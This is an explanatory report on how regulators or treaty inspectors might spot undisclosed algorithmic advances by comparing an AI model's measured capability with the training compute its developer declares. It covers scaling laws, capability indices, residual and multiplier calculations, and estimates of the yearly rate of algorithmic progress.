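# Detecting hidden algorithmic advances from capability that exceeds declared compute

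## What is being compared, and why would anyone compare it?

Training an AI model takes computation, and more computation generally produces a more capable model. Researchers have measured this relationship closely enough to estimate a model's performance from the computation used to train it. A developer that reports this amount to a regulator therefore also gives a rough idea of how capable the model should be. If the model turns out much better than that, one possible reason is that the developer has found a more efficient way to train models and kept it secret. An outsider might notice this by comparing declared computation with measured capability. The outsider could be a regulator overseeing companies, or a state that has signed an agreement to limit AI development and wants to check on the other signatories.

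Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. This figure is the model's declared compute. Testers give the model a large set of problems in mathematics, programming and science, and combine the results into one capability score. (The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a score of this kind.) They then fit a line, called the reference curve, through the scores of earlier models whose compute is known. The curve predicts a score of 140 for 2 × 10^25 operations, but the new model scores 150. The ten extra points are the residual. The testers can also use the curve to estimate compute from a score. A typical model would need about 10^26 operations to score 150. This is the new model's equivalent compute, and it is five times what the company declared.

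These numbers are invented, and whether ten points is a lot depends on how far models with honestly declared compute usually fall from the curve. If it is a lot, the testers have a flag, which is a residual large enough to justify asking the company questions but does not establish that the company broke a rule.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to determine it.

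One starts from the design of the model. A model contains some number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and it learns from some number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

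Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more careful calculation that includes the extra compute needed for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only these active parameters.

The other method starts from the hardware:

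training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed of a chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that the chips reach. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time idle until data or results from other chips arrive. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, they would need 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, consistent with the two to four months that large training runs tend to last. The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

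The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which operations to count is harder. Developers run many trial trainings before the final one, and Erben and colleagues would leave these out because they add to general know-how and do not set the finished model's parameters. They would also leave out the computation another model uses to write synthetic training text, although a recital of the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Two honest developers could therefore declare quite different figures for the same model. This accounting also matters to anyone looking for hidden methods, because developers usually find better methods in trial runs, and the declaration would omit the computation used to find them.

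### The stages of training, and what improves them

Most of the computation used to train a language model has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better; the exponential of the loss is the perplexity. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model can compress the information in text. Companies used to guard these numbers closely. In November 2026 OpenAI published them for 13 of its models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released Anthropic's loss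 curve two weeks later.

Post-training follows pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In post-training, a model learns to work through science problems, write code and behave as a useful assistant, and pretraining loss does not measure any of this. Post-training can raise particular abilities a great deal with modest amounts of computation. It is also growing. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 20% of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

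A developer can also improve performance during inference, when the finished model is run, by letting the model reason at length before it answers. This inference-time compute can raise a test score without any additional training.

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as a shift in the curve that relates compute to capability. If a developer filters its training data better or adopts a better way of encoding the positions of words, the curve moves to the left, meaning that less compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. A public method eventually shifts every developer's curve, but a method that one developer keeps secret shifts only that developer's curve. The residual is an attempt to detect this private shift from outside.

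### Why the gap attracts attention

People who design rules for AI like to base them on compute because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that large-scale training needs data centres full of chips, which outsiders can detect, count and restrict, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share, and a new training method may be only a few pages of code.

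A limit written in FLOP restrains capability only as long as training methods don't improve. If a treaty caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP, a signatory that doubles the efficiency of its methods can build what used to require 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors who count its chips will correctly report that it has complied. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties states face in verifying such a treaty.

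A cap would also do little to prevent the discovery of such methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and estimated the compute each one required. Half of them would still have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with hardware limited to eight H100 chips. Eight H100s fit in one server, which is too small to find by satellite.

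According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in late 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP applied to each run would have missed them. McCandlish added that people often overestimate the compute involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who concludes that compute alone is a poor thing to track when much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

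### Five explanations for the same ten points

The company that declared 2 × 10^25 operations and scored 150 may have a method that nobody else knows about. It may equally have used 10^26 operations and declared only a fifth, perhaps because part of the training took place on chips the regulator doesn't know about. Under-reporting can be accidental. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute behind their models.

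The declaration may also be accurate, with the capability coming from somewhere else. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can give a small model abilities that were developed using the compute of someone else's training run. Using a lot of inference-time compute during the test can also raise the score.

The score may be inflated. If the training data included the test questions, or close copies of them, the model has partly memorised the test and is less capable than it looks.

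Finally, the reference curve may be out of date. Methods improve every year, and most improvements spread, so a curve fitted to models from two years ago will make nearly every new model look suspicious, including those from developers who used only published methods.

An undisclosed method, undeclared compute, capability from outside the declared run, an inflated score and an outdated curve can each produce a residual of ten points, alone or in combination, so its size alone does not identify the cause. These causes also differ in how serious they are. Undeclared compute means that the declaration was false, whereas an outdated curve involves no concealment. Whether keeping a method secret is a violation depends on what the developer or state had agreed to disclose.

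### Who already has to count

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring developers to report training compute. According to Erben and colleagues, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so may pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, with evidence, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Article 53 and Annex XI also require providers of general-purpose models, whatever the model's size, to document the compute, training time and energy used for each model and to give this information to the AI Office on request. A European regulator can therefore already obtain the declared compute needed for the comparison.

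American law uses compute mainly to decide whom it covers. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the law requires transparency and incident reporting, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the models, and sets penalties of up to $1 million. A developer has to count its operations to know whether the law applies, but the law's duties concern safety rather than the count. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did require reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

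Federal bills introduced in 2026 would require some new disclosure, though little of it concerns compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes two of them in a report on automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require developers to explain how they weigh risk before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an unreleased model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. That comes closer to disclosing a hidden software advance, but the report would be about what the model can do. None of the provisions IFP lists would require a developer to state how much compute it used.

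IFP would like companies to publish how fast their models are improving in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as raw operations. It would also like them to publish how much of the improvement comes from pretraining, post-training, algorithms, data and distillation. A regulator with that breakdown would have to infer far less from the capability that declared compute doesn't explain. However, IFP wants the disclosure to be voluntary and advises against requiring it by law.

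### Who has proposed the comparison

Erben and colleagues again make the clearest proposal. They recommend that EU authorities look for models "performing unusually well for their reported compute" and investigate them further. Compute is known to predict pretraining loss, and loss is known to predict results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. They reason that a regulator can therefore work backwards from benchmark results to estimate compute, without needing trade secrets. They suggest using this method for spot checks on models that providers have declared to be well below the threshold.

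The study aims to detect under-reported compute. It acknowledges that methods improve, but treats this mainly as a reason to keep revising the threshold. Comparing capability with declared compute to look for undisclosed methods is a different idea, and few people, if any, seem to have proposed it explicitly.

The literature on verifying international agreements covers parts of this comparison. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, review ten methods, all aimed at unauthorised training runs or data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish checking the declared uses of compute from ruling out undeclared ones. They would rely on features built into chips, sensors in data centres, and people such as whistleblowers. They also warn that confirming a model took fewer than some number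 of operations does not establish that the rule addresses the original worry. Scher and Thiergart come closest to the full comparison. They observe that countries may want to evaluate each other's models to make sure that capabilities are advancing slowly, but they do not compare the results with declared compute.

The measuring tools come from researchers who study AI progress for its own sake. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models that took different tests on a single scale and uses it to estimate how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves. METR (2026) tries to work out how much of the recent gain in capabilities is due to AI systems doing AI research, which requires estimating what training compute and human researchers contributed. METR notes that such a measure always lags, because gains become visible only once they are in a model. A residual has the same delay,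 because an inspector cannot calculate one until the developer has trained the model and let somebody test it. By then, the developer may have been using the underlying method for months.

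## How does a compute figure become a predicted capability?

The oldest formulas of this kind predict a model's pretraining loss from the model's size and the amount of text it learns from. An inspector needs test scores, because they measure what a model can do. The formulas for predicting test scores were developed from the loss formulas and are less settled.

### From compute to loss

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the results:

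L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be certain how someone else's sentence will continue. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these penalties, while α and β set how quickly the penalties shrink as the model or its training data grows. All five constants come from the fit.

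Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must trade model size against the amount of text. Under a 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and others, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on the exam-style test MMLU. If DeepMind had kept its reasoning secret, outsiders would have seen two models with the same declared compute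 and clearly different results.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart and repeated the fit. The original fitting routine had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 distorted the penalty for limited text by about 13%. Their corrected version is:

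L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The model would have 289 billion parameters and train on 5.8 trillion tokens, and the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.91. That is only 0.09 above the floor of 1.82, and ten times more compute would remove about a third of that gap.

Such small differences make it risky to run the formula backwards, from loss to compute. With the original constants, even before rounding, a model would need about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a loss of 1.91, a thirteenth of the compute needed with the corrected ones. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same weakness in four published sets of training runs. They searched for alternative constants that fit each set at least as well as the standard ones. When they extended the curves to 300 times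 the compute of the largest run, the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146 between these alternatives. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further a model lies beyond the runs used for the fit.

### From loss to test results

Even a perfect prediction of a model's loss would not determine its score on a mathematics exam. Developers train on different text, so their models' losses are directly comparable only when measured on the same sample, and the choice of sample can change the ranking. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve relating loss to performance on HellaSwag, a test of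 common sense. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better for a given loss. On a test of conversational question answering, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

In a reanalysis of 46 tasks from an earlier study, performance improved smoothly as loss fell in 18, or 39%. In the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse, or stayed near chance until a sudden jump. Details of the test also mattered. Performance on a common-sense quiz improved steadily in one study but went up and down in another that offered fewer answer choices.

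Loss tracks capability much more closely when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding that models with the same training data and equal loss have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens. An inspector comparing two developers can rarely assume they used the same data, and a developer with secretly better data could gain capability that its loss doesn't reveal. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that researchers had not tested the earlier forecasting methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, the kinds of problems an inspector would want to include.

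An analyst can avoid these difficulties by relating test results directly to compute, leaving out loss. This works better with many tests combined than with any single one, because the oddities of individual tests partly cancel out.

### Combining many tests into one score

Different models take different tests, and tests go out of date. Early models score zero on the hardest ones, while recent models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* handles this with an equation similar to those that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

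score = σ(α(C − D))

C now means the model's capability, D means the test's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The curve flattens far above or below that point, so a model that scores 99% could be slightly or vastly too good for the test.

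The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so more than four fifths of the possible combinations of model and benchmark were missing. They kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks, which gave enough overlap to link them. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once. The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so the researchers fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

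On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The equation converts these to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with larger numbers, which is why the scores in the earlier example were 140 and 150.

This calculation does not use training compute. If it did, a larger compute budget would in itself raise a model's score, and comparing the score with declared compute would be circular.

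A single overall score hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. If a hidden method improved only programming, the rise in the overall score would therefore depend on how many programming tests the inspector included. The benchmark results also came from various sources, which did not all give the models the same instructions, tools and time to reason.

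### Relating the score to compute

With a capability score for each model, the researchers could connect capability to training compute, here written F:

C = k ln F + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, whether it starts from 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP. The slope k determines that number. The intercept b represents the quality of the methods and data, so if two models use equal compute, the one with the higher b is more capable.

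The researchers estimated k within families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. Fitting one line through all models would have included gains from better methods in k, because methods improved over the same years that compute budgets grew. Only three families had enough results, and all were Meta's. The value of k was 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. At that average, doubling compute adds 0.12 points and multiplying it by ten adds 0.39.

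Each family had four models, so the average rests on twelve models from one company. The researchers could not explain the low figure for Llama 3.1 and were suspicious of it, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. The low figure matters a good deal because a lower k means that added compute raises capability less, so more of any unexpected gain must come from something other than compute.

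Once k is fixed, every model whose compute and score are known has its own b, equal to C − k ln F. The researchers used the rise in b over time to estimate algorithmic progress. An inspector would check whether one developer's b is unusually high for its time.

### Efficiency as something to estimate

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) measured differences between developers using benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families. It used a statistical technique to find the few combinations of scores on which the models differed most. One combination, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within each family, this measure rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slope and intercept differed between families.

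This gave them a way to compare models across families. They pick a reference family f and ask how much compute a model from that family would need to match the model in question. They call the answer the model's f-equivalent FLOPs:

ln(equivalent compute) = (capability − intercept of f) / slope of f

Ruan and colleagues used Llama 2 as their reference family. Equivalent compute always depends on which reference is chosen, and a typical model from 2026 would look extremely efficient compared with Llama 2, which dates from 2023. They also tried to predict how large models would perform on difficult tasks from the results of smaller ones. Their ability measures predicted this much better than raw training FLOP did, probably because the same amount of compute produces different capability in different model families.

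Estimating a separate slope and intercept for every family requires several models from each, and an inspector may have only one. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep et al., 2024) assumes that all families share the same slopes and differ only in their intercepts, so one model is enough to estimate a new family's intercept. The idea comes from economics, where a similar equation measures how efficiently firms turn labour and capital into goods. *Sloth* treats the intercept as a measure of how efficiently a family turns compute into skill.

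They also warn that the intercept reflects everything particular to a model family, including its data quality and post-training. They gave the base and instruction-trained versions of a model separate intercepts, although both had the same pretraining. A high intercept shows that a developer gets more from its compute than others do, but not how.

*Sloth* treats parameters and training tokens separately, whereas most methods use only total FLOP. Developers often train a fairly small model on a lot of text because small models are cheaper to run. The corrected loss formula gives a 70-billion-parameter model trained with 10^25 FLOP about the same loss as a balanced model trained with half that compute. A curve based on total FLOP would therefore overestimate the model's capability, and a hidden method that doubled its efficiency would only bring it up to the predicted level, leaving no excess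 to detect. An inspector should ask for the number of parameters and tokens as well as the total FLOP.

The assumption that model families share slopes is convenient but only partly true. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) fitted more than 1,000 loss formulas to data from 485 models and often found very different constants in different families. Borrowing some constants from other families still worked in several cases. For OLMo, a family of open models, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% using only results from a 1-billion-parameter one. For Meta's OPT family, predictions for the largest model (175 billion parameters) were off by 15% to 37%, depending on the size of the models used for the fit.

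### Effective compute at Anthropic

Anthropic once used a related measure in its safety rules. The first version of its scaling policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements as well as additional compute. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) called for a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky areas had improved by the equivalent of at least a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute". With k = 0.168, a fourfold increase in compute is worth 0.23 points on the capability scale described above, although Anthropic used its own measurements rather than that scale.

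Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques also triggered an assessment. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of these improvements. So even a developer with full access to its own models could not express all its progress as a multiple of compute.

The policy's structure has since changed. According to Williams and Freund's GovAI commentary, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Version 3 puts more weight on reports about risk. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic is to publish these Risk Reports online and aims to have independent outsiders review them. It will redact some sensitive details, such as those about its training methods, which an inspector looking for a hidden advance would most like to see. The policy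 also has a threshold for automated AI research. The wording that Anthropic (2026) clarified in April concerned AI doubling the rate of progress. That wording describes a company's rate of progress, whereas the older fourfold rule described the gap between two models.

### Which models should set the curve?

To predict a score from declared compute, an inspector needs one value of b for the reference curve. The average b of recent models predicts the score of a typical developer's model. About half of honest developers would beat that score, so with this choice the inspector also has to decide how far above it a model must score to be flagged.

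An alternative is to draw the curve near the top of what developers have achieved. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. The curves are again S-shaped. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated score is 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

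The best scores that developers reach after post-training rise much more consistently with compute than the scores of models fresh from pretraining, where a model with more compute often scores lower than one with less. A model above the upper curve has outperformed nearly all others with the same compute, which is closer to what an inspector wants to know than whether it beats the average. The curve still has to be recent, especially for mathematics, where the upper limit kept rising.

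Zhang and colleagues count only the compute used to pretrain the underlying model. If a declaration also includes compute for reinforcement learning, the inspector has to subtract that compute before using their curve, or the predicted score will be too high. The same problem arises with any reference curve when the declared compute and the compute figures for the reference models include different things.

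### The residual and the multiplier

With F as the declared compute, the residual r is:

r = C − (k ln F + b)

Points are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert the residual into equivalent compute. Solving the curve's equation for the F that yields the measured score gives:

equivalent compute = declared compute × exp(r/k)

The factor exp(r/k) is the multiplier. It is 1 when a model performs exactly as predicted and below 1 when it does worse.

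Suppose a company declares 10^25 FLOP and the reference curve predicts a score of 2.40. (This score and the measured one are invented, but the values of k come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.) The natural logarithm of 10^25 is 57.56. With k = 0.168, the reference curve has b = 2.40 − 0.168 × 57.56 = −7.27. This is the score the line would give if extended back to a single operation, and the negative sign has no special meaning.

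Testers measure a score of 2.70, so the residual is 0.30. The multiplier is exp(0.30/0.168), or 6.0, and the model performs as if its developer had used 6 × 10^25 FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also compares its scores with the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In that relationship, fitted to models available in 2025, 0.30 points corresponds to tasks about three times as long.

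The multiplier depends heavily on k. If the predicted score stays at 2.40, the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12 gives a multiplier of 12 and the Llama 2 slope of 0.20 gives 4.5. In practice, changing k would probably change the prediction too. Reference models tend to be older and smaller than the model under inspection, so the inspector has to extrapolate to higher compute, and k sets the slope of that extrapolation. For example, if the reference models cluster around 10^24 FLOP with an average score of 2.013, the average slope again gives a prediction of 2.40 at 10^25 FLOP, but the prediction rises or falls with k.

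| Source of k | k | Multiplier if the prediction stays at 2.40 | Multiplier if the curve starts from 2.013 at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 12 | 31 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 3.1 |

The inspector could report a multiplier of 3 or of 31 from the same declaration and test results. Part of this spread comes from extending the curve, and reference models with about as much compute as the declared model would remove that part. Reducing the rest would require measuring k in more model families, preferably recent ones from several developers.

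The equation also describes an advance badly if its benefit depends on model size. It assumes that better methods raise b and leave k unchanged, so a new method is worth the same multiple of compute for a small model as for a large one. The researchers acknowledge that progress may also change k, but they had too little data to test this. If a method made no difference at 10^22 FLOP but raised the slope above that point from 0.168 to 0.20, it would be worth about 1.5 times the compute at 10^23 FLOP and nearly four times at 10^25, measured against the old curve. An inspector who tested only the developer's small models could easily miss it.

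## How much improvement is ordinary for the date?

The multiplier of 6.0 in the last example assumed an up-to-date reference curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes it possible to estimate how fast a curve goes out of date. Among the most capable models of their time, the intercept b rose by 0.297 points a year. The residual in the example was 0.30 points, so if the inspector's curve was a year old, ordinary progress would explain all of it.

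An inspector can correct for this by subtracting the expected rise from the residual r:

adjusted residual = r − g × t

Here t is the age of the curve in years and g is the yearly rise in b. The researchers' estimates of g run from about 0.1 to 0.5 points a year. The table applies that range to the example, with k fixed at 0.168.

| Age of the curve | Residual left | Multiplier left |
|---|---|---|
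| New | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| 3 months | 0.23 (0.18 to 0.28) | 3.8 (2.8 to 5.1) |
| 6 months | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25) | 2.5 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| 12 months | 0.00 (−0.20 to 0.20) | 1.0 (0.3 to 3.3) |

With a year-old curve, the same test result could come from a model three times as efficient as its contemporaries or from one only a third as efficient. An inspector would therefore want a curve at most a few months old. But few models come out in a few months, and fewer still have known training compute.

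### Estimates of the yearly rate

A rise in b can also be expressed as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 each year. Across the three Llama families used to estimate k, estimates of this factor range from 1 (no reduction) to 50. The central estimate is 4 with the slope from Llama 2 and 20 with the slope from Llama 3.1.

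The researchers also tracked the most efficient models at each date, those with the highest b. These are often not the most capable models, because a developer can build the most capable model by spending more on compute. Among these efficient models, the compute needed fell by a factor of 9 a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. An inspector who draws the curve near the highest efficiency developers have achieved should use this faster rate.

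Both corrections are partly circular. If a leading developer uses a secret method, its models raise the measured trend, so subtracting the trend removes some of the advance the inspector is looking for.

Earlier work found slower progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law that included a term for the date, using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given pretraining performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months. Policy papers often round the yearly factor to 3. Scher and Thiergart illustrate it with a model that takes 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 and about 1,000 two years later. In the example with the sixfold multiplier, an inspector who assumed a factor of 3 a year would attribute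 that much to the curve being a year old and would still have a factor of 2 to explain. But the estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses the gains from post-training.

Estimates of progress are much higher when they measure how quickly other developers catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tracked, over time, the least compute any developer had used to reach each of a series of capability levels. This minimum fell by a factor of 16 per year for the median level and about 60 in a weighted average. Latecomers have an easier task because they know the capability is achievable and can train on the outputs of models that already have it. The yearly factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, and the post's forecast for the following year was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

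In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had produced the result by making later models look more efficient by comparison. Removing both lowered the average to 44× per year and left the median at 16×.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates progress shared by all developers from advantages particular to one developer or model. It covers 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by a factor of 7.5. In the same data, the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score fell 50-fold.

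How much improvement an inspector should treat as ordinary therefore depends on the model. A small model that matches last year's leading models with a twentieth of their compute is roughly on the catch-up trend. The developer of a record-setting model has nobody to copy, so the inspector should allow for less improvement.

The rate also changes over time. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, nearly all the shared progress came by the first half of 2024, and the following months added nothing measurable. More recent evidence shows acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Cotra and Denain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland,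 Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

These figures can include the effect of larger compute budgets, so they don't give a new value for g. But if b now rises twice as fast as before, a curve only six months old would explain the whole residual in the example. Epoch AI reviewed the estimates, tried to allow for post-training, and settled on a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

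### When the gain depends on scale

Most of these calculations assume that the benefit of a better method doesn't depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with old and new methods. They compared LSTMs, a type of language model common before 2017, with Transformers, the design that replaced them. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

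Most later refinements brought small gains that did not grow with scale. They also overlapped, so all the tested changes together saved little more than a third of what multiplying their separate savings would give. An inspector who calculated the ordinary rate of improvement by combining published gains would therefore overestimate it.

Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move to Transformers and the adoption of Chinchilla's balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI criticises how far the results are extrapolated.

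If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference models. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same methods. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold. An inspector with an outdated reference could therefore mistake a larger compute budget for a better method.

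Using reference models that are recent and similar in size to the declared model reduces this error. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is small if companies measure their progress every few months, and guesses that they do.

A treaty could change the ordinary rate of improvement. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute. If they are right, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. An inspector who kept using the historical rate would then attribute too much of a capability gain to ordinary progress and might miss a hidden advance. The finding that half of the past innovations in one catalogue would have been possible under a tight cap suggests that the slowdown might be modest.

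### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better data from the gains from better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public text dataset. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At that level of compute, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so new data helped even with an old recipe.

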